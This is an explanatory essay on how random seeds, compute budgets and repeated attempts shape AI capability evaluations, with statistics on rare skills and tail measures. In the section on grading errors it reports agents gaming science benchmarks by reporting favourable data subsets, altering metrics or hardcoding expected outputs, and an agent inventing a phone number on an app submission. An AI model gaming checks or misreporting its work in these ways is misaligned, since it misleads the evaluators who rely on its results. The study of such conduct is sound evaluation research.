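MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A model scores near zero only if it fails to give a valid answer letter. The two clusters mostly separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't, although some of the successful runs also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. Learning the format is a much more basic skill than the word "capability" suggests, but it still matters to an evaluator, who would record the model from one run as incapable of the test and the model from another as capable.

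The clusters in the 10% mixture also appeared in the loss, and the researchers checked them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap as large as the observed one would occur less than one time in a thousand. The loss also showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, especially among the weak models from the 5% mixture, whose accuracies were all close to zero.

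By contrast, the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Developers watch this loss during training, but here they could not have used it to tell that the runs had split.

A dip test is suited to detecting a fairly even split. If only one or two runs in 80 had learned the format, they would hardly have changed the test's result, and a researcher would probably have called them outliers. Zhao and colleagues have shown convincingly that clusters exist. Their evidence for *rare* successful clusters is weaker and rests mostly on the gradual change in $q$. If the share of successes rises through 50%, it presumably passed through 2% earlier, unless it was already above 2% at the minimum capacity.

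In a third set of experiments, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, as English speakers do, and turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other always moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Other sentences in the training data encouraged one rule or the other.

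When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but the seed affected which rule they learned. Even when all the sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned the wrong one.

### Why chance decides whether a model learns a skill

A follow-up study suggests a mechanism. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which controls how much that token influences the next prediction. Many skills need a sparse pattern, in which a head puts nearly all its weight on a few relevant tokens. Early in training, the weights are almost even, and the model has to find the useful pattern among many others.

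Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for this in the PolyPythias models, whose average scores had varied little between seeds. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then started again, stopping at 8, so the correct next token was 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to answer it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, but at very different points in training. The larger models learned it earlier on average. In each case, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

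The researchers then took the checkpoint just before a leap and replaced only its attention patterns with those from the checkpoint just after it. Using the later patterns in 16 heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. For the repeated list, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that found the matching place in the first list. The same method worked on three other simple tasks, including one in which the model must work out which of two named people received something.

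This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part. It doesn't explain why one seed finds them sooner than another, so Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task in which they knew the correct pattern. The model was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on whether three particular bits of the first 16 added up to an odd number. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 4,960 from 32. With 16 bits, the models learned one output at a time in sudden steps, in an order that varied by seed. With 32 bits, they almost always failed within 10,000 training steps, except when each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. When the researchers nudged attention towards the correct bits in the 16-bit task, the models learned it almost immediately.

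The researchers suspect that each attention head searches separately, which would explain why adding heads helped. A simple model of such a search shows how $q$ could rise smoothly. Suppose a run has a fixed chance $h$ of finding the pattern in each thousand training steps, and that it never loses the pattern afterwards. After $n$ thousand steps,

$$q = 1-(1-h)^n.$$

The PolyPythias runs lasted 143,000 steps. If $h$ is 0.5%, about 51% of runs would find the pattern in that time. If $h$ is 0.014%, about 2% would, and doubling the training length would raise the figure to about 4%. Anything that speeds up the search, including a larger model, raises $q$ in the same gradual way.

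A rare run may simply have learned a skill earlier than other runs. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with experiments on six model sizes, with three seeds each. Seeds typically differed by 300 to 3,600 steps in when they learned a hard task, but all of them learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. If that order holds generally, the other runs would have learned the exceptional run's skill with more training. This matters little to someone deciding whether to release a model, because the finished model either has the skill or lacks it. With only three seeds per size, the experiments could not show whether one run in fifty departs from the usual order.

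Reinforcement learning can split runs in another way, because a model learns from its own successes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026), small agents learned to solve equations step by step, and most of the equations needed a change of variables. With 10,000 training equations, every run's final accuracy on new equations was either at most 10% or between 27% and 91%. In the failed runs, at least 85% of the training successes came from a single class of equations that was easy to solve during training. Those agents kept getting rewards for what they already did and almost never solved equations that needed a change of variables. In the successful runs, the successes were spread across the classes. The two groups are less distinct than in the addition experiments, though, because the gap between 10% and 27% is small compared with the range of the upper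 group.

### Many hidden splits behind one steady score

These results are compatible with the stable averages that support the other view. Suppose a benchmark draws on 1,000 separate skills, and each run has a 2% chance of learning each one. A run would learn 20 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Nearly every run would learn between 10 and 30, and the total scores would form one narrow peak. Yet each model would have about 20 skills that almost all the other models lacked. Baherwani and colleagues favour a hypothesis of this kind, in which smooth overall progress is the sum of many abrupt discoveries.

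Averages would then predict general ability well but any particular skill poorly. This matters most when an evaluator cares about one skill, such as escaping a restricted computer system, and most of a benchmark's questions measure something else.

The example assumes that runs acquire the skills independently. All 1,000 skills might instead depend on one prerequisite. If 10% of runs learn it, and each of those runs then has a 20% chance of learning each skill, each skill still appears in 2% of all runs and the average run still has 20 skills. But 90% of runs have none, and the other 10% have about 200 each. Shared prerequisites could therefore produce a model that is exceptional at many skills at once. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found are plausible prerequisites, because copying from earlier text is useful for many tasks. Nobody has measured how strongly such skills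 cluster in large models.

### How easily a few runs miss a rare skill

If 2% of runs acquire a skill, a developer who trains one model will miss it 98% of the time. With ten runs, the developer will miss it $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, of the time. Even with 80 runs, the number Zhao and colleagues used for each Qwen mixture, the developer would miss it about 20% of the time.

The average would give almost no warning, and extra tests of the models that lack the skill don't help either, since it is absent from their weights. (Seeing no case in a set of runs does put an upper limit on how common the skill can be, but with ten runs that limit is loose, and a forecast fitted to those ten would have no trace of the second cluster.)

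Conversely, a developer might train one model, find the skill and attribute it to a change in the training data. If the skill was a one-in-fifty accident, a second run with the same data would lack it 98% of the time. Retesting the first model on new questions would show that it has the skill, but not whether the recipe reliably produces it.

### Rare behaviour in agents and fine-tuned models

Studies of propensity and of safeguards (how reliably a model declines harmful requests) also provide evidence about unusual runs. They show how far models from the same recipe can differ, although they do not measure capability.

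*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) has the largest set of repeated runs among them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a coloured line in a small maze, then offered each agent two new objects. For example, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line might be offered a green line and a yellow gem, to test whether it had learned the shape or the colour. Some agents went for the line and others for the gem, although they differed only in their seeds. This was partly because a screen displays yellow as red plus green, so an agent could learn to find the line through either colour channel, and training favoured neither.

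In a further experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze efficiently. A thousand mazes are enough to show that this difference was not due to luck in the testing.

One case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of the frequency, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers found Agent-439 by searching 22 measurements per agent for anything unusual, and with that many measurements, at least one agent will nearly always stand out. They dismiss another oddity on their list as almost certainly a statistical artefact. Several of the other outliers had lost abilities, such as one that did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. None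 was reported as unusually good at the task it had trained for, so the experiment supports the claim that rare runs behave differently but does not test whether rare runs are highly capable.

Fine-tuned language models also vary in how often they comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary, harmless instructions with five seeds per setting, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the setting with the largest gap between seeds, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. If the five models had been equally safe, randomness in their answers would have produced a gap of at most about 5 points on average. The 9-point gap is larger than that, but it is also the largest from many settings. The five scores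 vary, but they don't suggest that there are two kinds of model.

The clearest seed comparison in very large models has the same limitation. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using two seeds for each. They tested whether this narrow training would make the models express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither.

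In each of the three mixed results, both seeds moved the model in the same direction, but only one moved it far enough to pass the significance test. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the shifts were 0.99 and 2.06 on a ten-point scale. The two runs differed in degree, and two runs are too few to reveal clusters.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of pretraining and safety training. The researchers took one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. They then measured whether pairs of models failed on the same safety prompts.

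| What the two models shared | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed changed the pattern of failures much more than a new safety-training seed did, and changing the data as well made little further difference. If capabilities behave the same way, developers could learn little about the spread between models by repeating only the last and cheapest stage of training. At a correlation of 0.811, the models still mostly fail on the same prompts, so this is again evidence of variation but not of separate clusters.

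### Whether the split survives in larger models

All the clear splits come from small or partly retrained models, and several of the experiments suggest that larger models give more consistent results. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, runs of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model split into two clusters, while runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored around or above chance. Baherwani and colleagues found the same trend on the repeated list of numbers. If a frontier model is hundreds of times larger again, perhaps every run learns everything it can from the training recipe.

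*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives this objection a broader basis by comparing the next-token probabilities of same-size models, using five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The models became more alike at first, when they had learned little beyond how common each word is. They moved apart between about 250 and 2,000 training steps, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had started. For rare tokens, however, the models ended up further apart than they had been before training.

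The usual reply is that runs of a larger model agree on the skills where runs of smaller models split, but split on harder ones. Zhao and colleagues have direct evidence for this in one case. When they reduced the share of MMLU questions below 10%, using 20 seeds per data mixture, runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also formed clusters. The larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so some of the larger model's consistency at 10% may come from the extra training. That would still fit the mixture model, in which more training raises $q$, but it makes the effect of size harder to judge.

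The grammar experiment is stronger support because its six-layer models split and its three-layer models did not. Results on the repeated-list task also became less uniform when Baherwani and colleagues made it harder. All ten 410-million-parameter models completed the original prompt, but only seven completed every variation in a follow-up test. After O'Keeffe removed a badly chosen penalty from the reward, none of nine runs got stuck on a small set of equations, but some runs still got stuck on a set ten times larger.

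These examples make the reply plausible at small scale. They don't show that it holds at every scale, and Baherwani and colleagues, whose largest model had 410 million parameters, call that an open question. The claim could also become impossible to refute, because whenever all the runs learn a skill, a supporter can say that the split has moved to a harder one. To test the claim fairly, researchers would need to choose the skills in advance, find those that roughly half the runs of a large model learn, and check whether scores on them form two groups or spread evenly across the range. An even spread would count against the claim.

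Nobody appears to have published such a test on a frontier model. The ten 7-billion-parameter models from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* seem to be the largest that anyone has trained from scratch with different seeds. Those runs changed only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, which leaves out a usual source of variation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered their experiment infeasible to repeat on frontier models, and their own runs took about 40 minutes each on one graphics processor.

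A developer could begin with partial retraining, which takes less compute than training from scratch. It could replace the last layers of a much larger model with random weights, as Zhao and colleagues did with Qwen, and train the model further on a skill it only just manages to learn. If the results formed two clusters, that would show that splits can occur at that size. A single cluster would not rule out splits in models trained from scratch, because the runs would share most of their pretraining, which is where Chang and colleagues found most of the variation between siblings.

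## The case for judging capability by the best run

Someone with access to a finished model can keep running it until it succeeds. Its best run may therefore be a better measure of how dangerous it is than its average run. Suppose a model completes a harmful task once in fifty attempts. Its average score of 2% looks negligible, but a user who makes 149 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

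The same reasoning applies to training. A developer that happens to produce one unusually able model can copy its weights as often as it likes, so the product of a rare training run can become the model everybody uses. But nearly all the evidence comes from repeated attempts by a single trained model, because those are what evaluators can afford.

The user already has whatever a successful run produced, even if nobody can repeat it, so it matters less here whether the success was luck. On the averaging view, evaluators should discount such a success as luck.

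### Favourable conditions and a single long run

An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, messy task in the real world, usually only once or a few times, and people then judge the result by reading the logs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the limit of what agents can do, evaluators need to measure best-case performance, meaning what an agent achieves with enough resources to get past incidental failures such as a CAPTCHA or a crashed server. They argue for this mainly because it gives early warning. What agents can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare.

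In their own trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent could not find login details it had already received. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark would have had to remove the four outside obstacles in advance or count them against the agent.

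This trial tested the "best case" in the sense of one attempt under the best conditions, rather than the best of many attempts. The agent made one full attempt, after two rehearsals that stopped short of submission, with a large budget and a person on hand to help. One success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100% (a 95% confidence interval). Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success can show that a task is feasible but gives little information about a typical attempt. They also accept that such trials can't be used to rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. They recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside the best case.

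### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

Results on AISI's 32-step simulation, "The Last Ones", show what a few more attempts add. The counts for Claude models come from two AISI posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from the counts.

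| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap heavily. If nine successes were scattered at random over the twenty attempts, they would split between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as six and three 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so these counts alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one could not complete, is further evidence that it is better, but that evidence also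 rests on only three successes.

The uncertainty matters much less for the claim that the capability exists. Even if the early checkpoint's true success rate were 7%, the bottom of its interval, ten more attempts would have about a 50% chance of including a complete attack. Three successes in ten attempts are enough to show that a determined user could get the model to finish the attack in this simulation.

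Failures are weaker evidence than successes. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, but its true success rate could be as high as 31%, slightly above the rate observed for the early Mythos Preview. The two models are easier to separate by the number of steps completed, since Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the early Mythos Preview averaged 22. Judging by the best run alone would ignore these averages. It would also rate both Mythos checkpoints and GPT-5.5 as equal, since each completed all 32 steps at least once.

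### How far the result depends on the computing budget

Each attempt in those tests had a budget of 100 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million each would have expected no successes, however many times they repeated the experiment.

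AISI first measured this effect with the security company Irregular, on shorter cyber tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a solution only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget $B$:

$$S(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B.$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. It gains 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling, and the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt. The line must eventually flatten because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

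In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside cybersecurity by running six models on five other benchmarks. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in a model's memory. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the typical published level, or above the top of the range where published budgets vary.

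| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

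The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical budgets were already large. On HealthBench, raising the budget more than 600-fold made little difference, perhaps because the models had no way to check their medical advice. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large token budgets. They solved harder tasks and were more consistent on tasks within their reach. Testing with a small budget can therefore underestimate a new model's ability more than an old one's. AISI estimates that at 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, that estimate rises to about 14 hours.

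McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether a fixed budget was better spent on one long attempt or ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts raised the average share of questions solved at least once from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### Varying attempts and rounds together

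Some tasks require several steps in sequence, and no number of shorter attempts can replace them. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search tool first has to find out who the director is. If it can search only once per attempt, it will fail however often it retries, unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts (pass@k) when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction with the environment. It is estimated in the same way as pass@k, separately for each value of $T$. For example, if one of 64 attempts succeeds with a limit of five rounds, the estimates are 1.6% for PASS@(1,5), 12.5% for PASS@(8,5) and 100% for PASS@(64,5). Increasing $k$ shows what more attempts can achieve, and increasing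 $T$ shows what longer ones can.

The researchers used the measure to test whether reinforcement learning gives an agent new abilities or only makes it more reliable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool and compared it with the untrained version on 100 questions that each required two linked searches. With five rounds and one attempt, the untrained model was slightly ahead, at 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at around four attempts and led by 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. Milletarì and Kundu found the opposite pattern on business tasks, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but made almost no difference at 20 attempts.

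Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence is thin. Five questions were solved only by the trained model and one only by the untrained model. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 1% chance per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time. Their own analysis suggests that training mostly made the agent choose more often among strategies it already had, which sounds more like improved reliability than a new ability.

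The measure is useful even if that conclusion is wrong. After two rounds, both models gained little from doing more, so further gains came mainly from more attempts.

### Insights that only some runs reach

The best run may matter most in scientific research, because a discovery needs to happen only once. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each run had 12 hours and eight GPUs. On six of the benchmarks, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times. The table shows the improvements over the published model for three of those six.

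| Task | Improvement in each of four runs | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up signals in a dark-matter search | 7.4%, 7.7%, 7.1%, 7.8% | Routine engineering |
| Mapping and detecting features on Mars | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | A stronger existing network |
| Predicting flows in a power grid | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | A new training objective, in two runs |

On the power-grid task, two runs found a less obvious way to train the model, which was to build the physical balance of power into the training objective. The other two runs did not find it and improved the model only about half as much. The four-run average of 47.9% falls between these two results and does not represent any of the runs. The large gain on the Mars task appeared in every run, so large gains can be consistent across runs.

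Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from insight vary more between runs than gains from engineering. That is plausible, but only one of the six repeated benchmarks involved an insight, and two of its four runs found it, which is compatible with a true discovery rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

They use the benchmarks to look for discoveries and decline to rank the agents. Their results support that choice. In the main comparison, Opus 4.6 averaged a 10.4% improvement and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.6%. If the power-grid run had been the one that reached 29.4%, Opus's average would have dropped below 9% and Sonnet would have come first. But someone who wants a better power-grid model can keep the best of the four runs and ignore the rest.

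### Best scores grow with the number of attempts

A common objection to best scores is that anyone can raise them by trying more often. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ independent scores is

$$E[\max(Y_1,\ldots,Y_n)] = \mu + m_n\sigma,$$

where $m_n$ depends only on $n$. The table gives its value, with two invented agents as examples. Agent A averages 50 with a standard deviation of 4, and Agent B averages 48 with a standard deviation of 6.

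| Runs of each agent | $m_n$ | Expected best score, Agent A | Expected best score, Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 63.0 | 67.4 |

If one laboratory reports the best of 100 runs and another reports the best of 10, the first has an advantage of almost one standard deviation even when their agents are identical. Best scores are therefore comparable only when effort is equal, including the number of attempts, the budget for each, the tools and any human help.

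Even when two agents get the same number of runs, their ranking can depend on that number. Agent A wins with one run each, but Agent B wins with ten because its results vary more. A supporter of the best-run view can accept this, since B would be more useful to someone who can make many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, from small to large, which would show where the ranking reverses.

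Discarded runs also count as effort. In the science experiments, Zhong and colleagues reran an agent whenever it failed to save a usable model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on the dark-matter task, but it needed five runs to produce anything they could score. A user would have had to pay for all five, even though the researchers were not choosing the highest of five scores.

Whether the growth of the maximum reflects anything real depends on why the scores vary. Jordan's best image classifier on one half of the test was merely average on the other half, so training more classifiers and picking the top scorer would mostly have selected for luck. The flight-delay programs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka collected did differ in quality, so someone who kept the best of 52 would usually have had a better program, at least for flights from the same year. (Normal scores are also only a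 convenient assumption. On a test with a maximum of 32 steps, the best score stops rising once one run has completed them all.)

### Lucky guesses and grading errors

Grading errors barely change an average, but they can make the best run show a capability the model doesn't have. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, a model that can't do a task at all has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 100 attempts.

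To guard against false passes, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if at least two independent attempts succeed. With five attempts and a 1% rate of false passes, an incapable model would qualify about 0.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% if one success were enough. But the rule also misses rare abilities. A model that really solves a task one time in ten would qualify only 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one success were enough.

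Requiring two successes doesn't help if the grader makes the same mistake each time, or if every attempt gives a model many chances to guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the software showed models whether each answer was right, allowing more submissions raised the share of questions they eventually answered correctly by 25.2 percentage points. Without this feedback, the gain was 9.3 points, so most of the improvement depended on feedback based on the correct answers. Even the 9.3-point figure counts any correct submission, whether or not the model ended up preferring it.

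Agents can also exploit a weak grader. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues found severe cheating on five of 12 scientific tasks. Some agents reported results only for a favourable part of the test data, and others altered the metric or wrote the expected outputs directly into the program. The researchers then hid the test data, had a separate agent calculate the scores and another inspect each run for misconduct. They found no cheating in the main experiments, and auditors from three model families caught every known case from the pilot.

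People can be lenient graders too. Apple approved the breathing-exercise app even though its sound switch did nothing and the agent had invented the phone number on the application form. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented number in the logs. Reading one successful run carefully can catch such problems and takes much less work than reading hundreds, so judging by the best run at least directs attention to the run that most needs checking.

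### When failed attempts are costly

Retrying works only if a failed attempt leaves the user free to try again. In AISI's simulation it always does, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the whole effort, for example because a defender notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

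$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | Success rate of 30% per attempt | Success rate of 1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 100% | 30% | 1% |

If there is no risk of being stopped, both models eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 10% risk of being stopped, the model that succeeds 30% of the time is still dangerous, while the one that succeeds 1% of the time usually fails for good. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a one-in-a-hundred success as a serious threat to a defended target, but it has little force against success rates like those AISI observed, if they carried over to such a target.

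Money is a smaller obstacle. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's study with Irregular, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, a success rate of one in a hundred would mean about $1,000 per success. A very small token limit can raise the cost per success because few attempts finish, while a very large one wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong.

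The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so scoring the first or last submission instead of the best lowered the results. A small pilot suggested that another language model could pick out many of the better answers on some benchmarks. It makes sense to generate a hundred versions of a computer program and keep the one that works, because software can test them automatically, but a patient with a hundred different pieces of medical advice would have a much harder time finding the right one.

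## Measures of the extreme runs and how many runs they need

The best score in a set of runs tends to rise with the number of runs, so it is a poor measure of a recipe or a model. Statisticians have several other measures of extreme outcomes, which can give very different impressions of the same scores. They all depend on a handful of runs, or on none if the worrying outcome has not happened yet.

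### Four measures and ten scores

Let $Y$ be the score of a run and $Q_u$ its $u$ quantile, the lowest score that at least a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed. The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the scores:

$$\text{IQR} = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}.$$

An upper quantile such as $Q_{0.95}$ and the exceedance probability $P(Y>t)$ for a threshold $t$ describe the high end instead. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of the highest fraction $\alpha$ of scores:

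$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q_u\,du.$$

Suppose ten training runs of one recipe score 12, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 and 28, and a score above 25 would trigger extra safeguards. The table shows how removing the run that scored 28 affects each measure.

| Measure | All ten runs | Without the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| Interquartile range | 2 | 2 |
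| 0.95 quantile | 28 | 17 |
| Average of the top 20% | 22.5 | 16.6 |
| Share of runs above 25 | 10% | 0% |
| 95% interval for that share | 0.3–45% | 0–34% |

(Twenty per cent of nine runs is 1.8 runs, so the 17 counts in full and one 16 has a weight of 0.8.)

Every measure of the upper tail changes a great deal, but the interquartile range does not change because it excludes the top quarter of runs. Researchers often drop an outlier to get a stable mean, but dropping one here would determine whether the recipe appears to produce dangerous models at all.

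The quantile is also sensitive to the cut-off. The 0.9 quantile of the ten scores is 17, and the 0.95 quantile is 28. Software that interpolates between neighbouring scores may give a 0.95 quantile of about 23, although no run scored close to that.

The top-20% tail average of 22.5 has a similar problem because it averages an ordinary run with an exceptional one. But it has the advantage of reflecting how high the extreme scores are. If the top score were 90 instead of 28, the share above 25 would still be 10%, but the tail average would rise to 53.5.

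For a decision that depends on a threshold, the exceedance probability seems the better main figure to report, because readers can easily see that it is based on one run in ten. The interval from 0.3% to 45% covers everything from a very rare event to one that happens in almost half of all runs. With so few runs, an evaluator may as well publish all ten scores.

### Measures built for reliability

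The most developed set of measures for repeated runs comes from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) distinguished three kinds of variation: instability within a single training run, differences between training runs, and differences between evaluations of one finished model. For each, they measured the ordinary spread and the risk of a very bad outcome.

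| Where the variation occurs | Ordinary spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over time within a training run | IQR of changes in the score over a short window | CVaR of sudden drops, and of falls from an earlier peak |
| Across training runs | IQR of the runs' scores | CVaR of final scores |
| Across evaluation runs of one trained model | IQR of scores | CVaR of scores |

They chose the interquartile range over the standard deviation because training scores are often bimodal, with some runs near the starting level and others near the final one. But the interquartile range can miss a small second cluster. If failed runs all score 0 and successful ones all score 90, the range stays at 0 until a quarter of the runs succeed, then jumps to 90.

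Chan and colleagues ranked common algorithms on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable. A developer who looked only at median scores could have chosen an algorithm that occasionally failed badly.

Chan and colleagues define risk by the lower tail, as $E[X \mid X \leq Q_\alpha(X)]$, the average of the worst performers. That makes sense for someone who needs a robot to work every time, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities needs the average of the best performers, and the two can be almost unrelated. In the ten-score example, the bottom-20% average is 12.5 with the exceptional run and 12.4 without it, and the recipe would look very reliable on this measure in either case.

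The researchers estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw a new set of runs from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the measure each time. This works poorly for the upper tail of a small set. About 35% of resamples of the ten scores would leave out the 28, and the 95% bootstrap interval for the top-20% average would extend from about 16 to 28. It could not extend higher, because resampling cannot produce a score above the highest one observed.

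Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, applied these measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They compared ways of rewarding the agents, with 25 training runs per setting and 1,000 evaluation episodes for the finished agents. The score was the number of compromised machines, so lower was better. Unusually, they calculated the 5% tail on both sides. These are the results for three of the rewards on a 13-machine network.

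| Reward during training | Average | Lowest 5% (best) | Highest 5% (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A point whenever the network was safe | 1.29 | 0.97 | 3.11 |
| The same, with a penalty for serious breaches | 1.35 | 0.97 | 2.93 |
| The simulator's standard detailed penalties | 1.41 | 1.06 | 2.02 |

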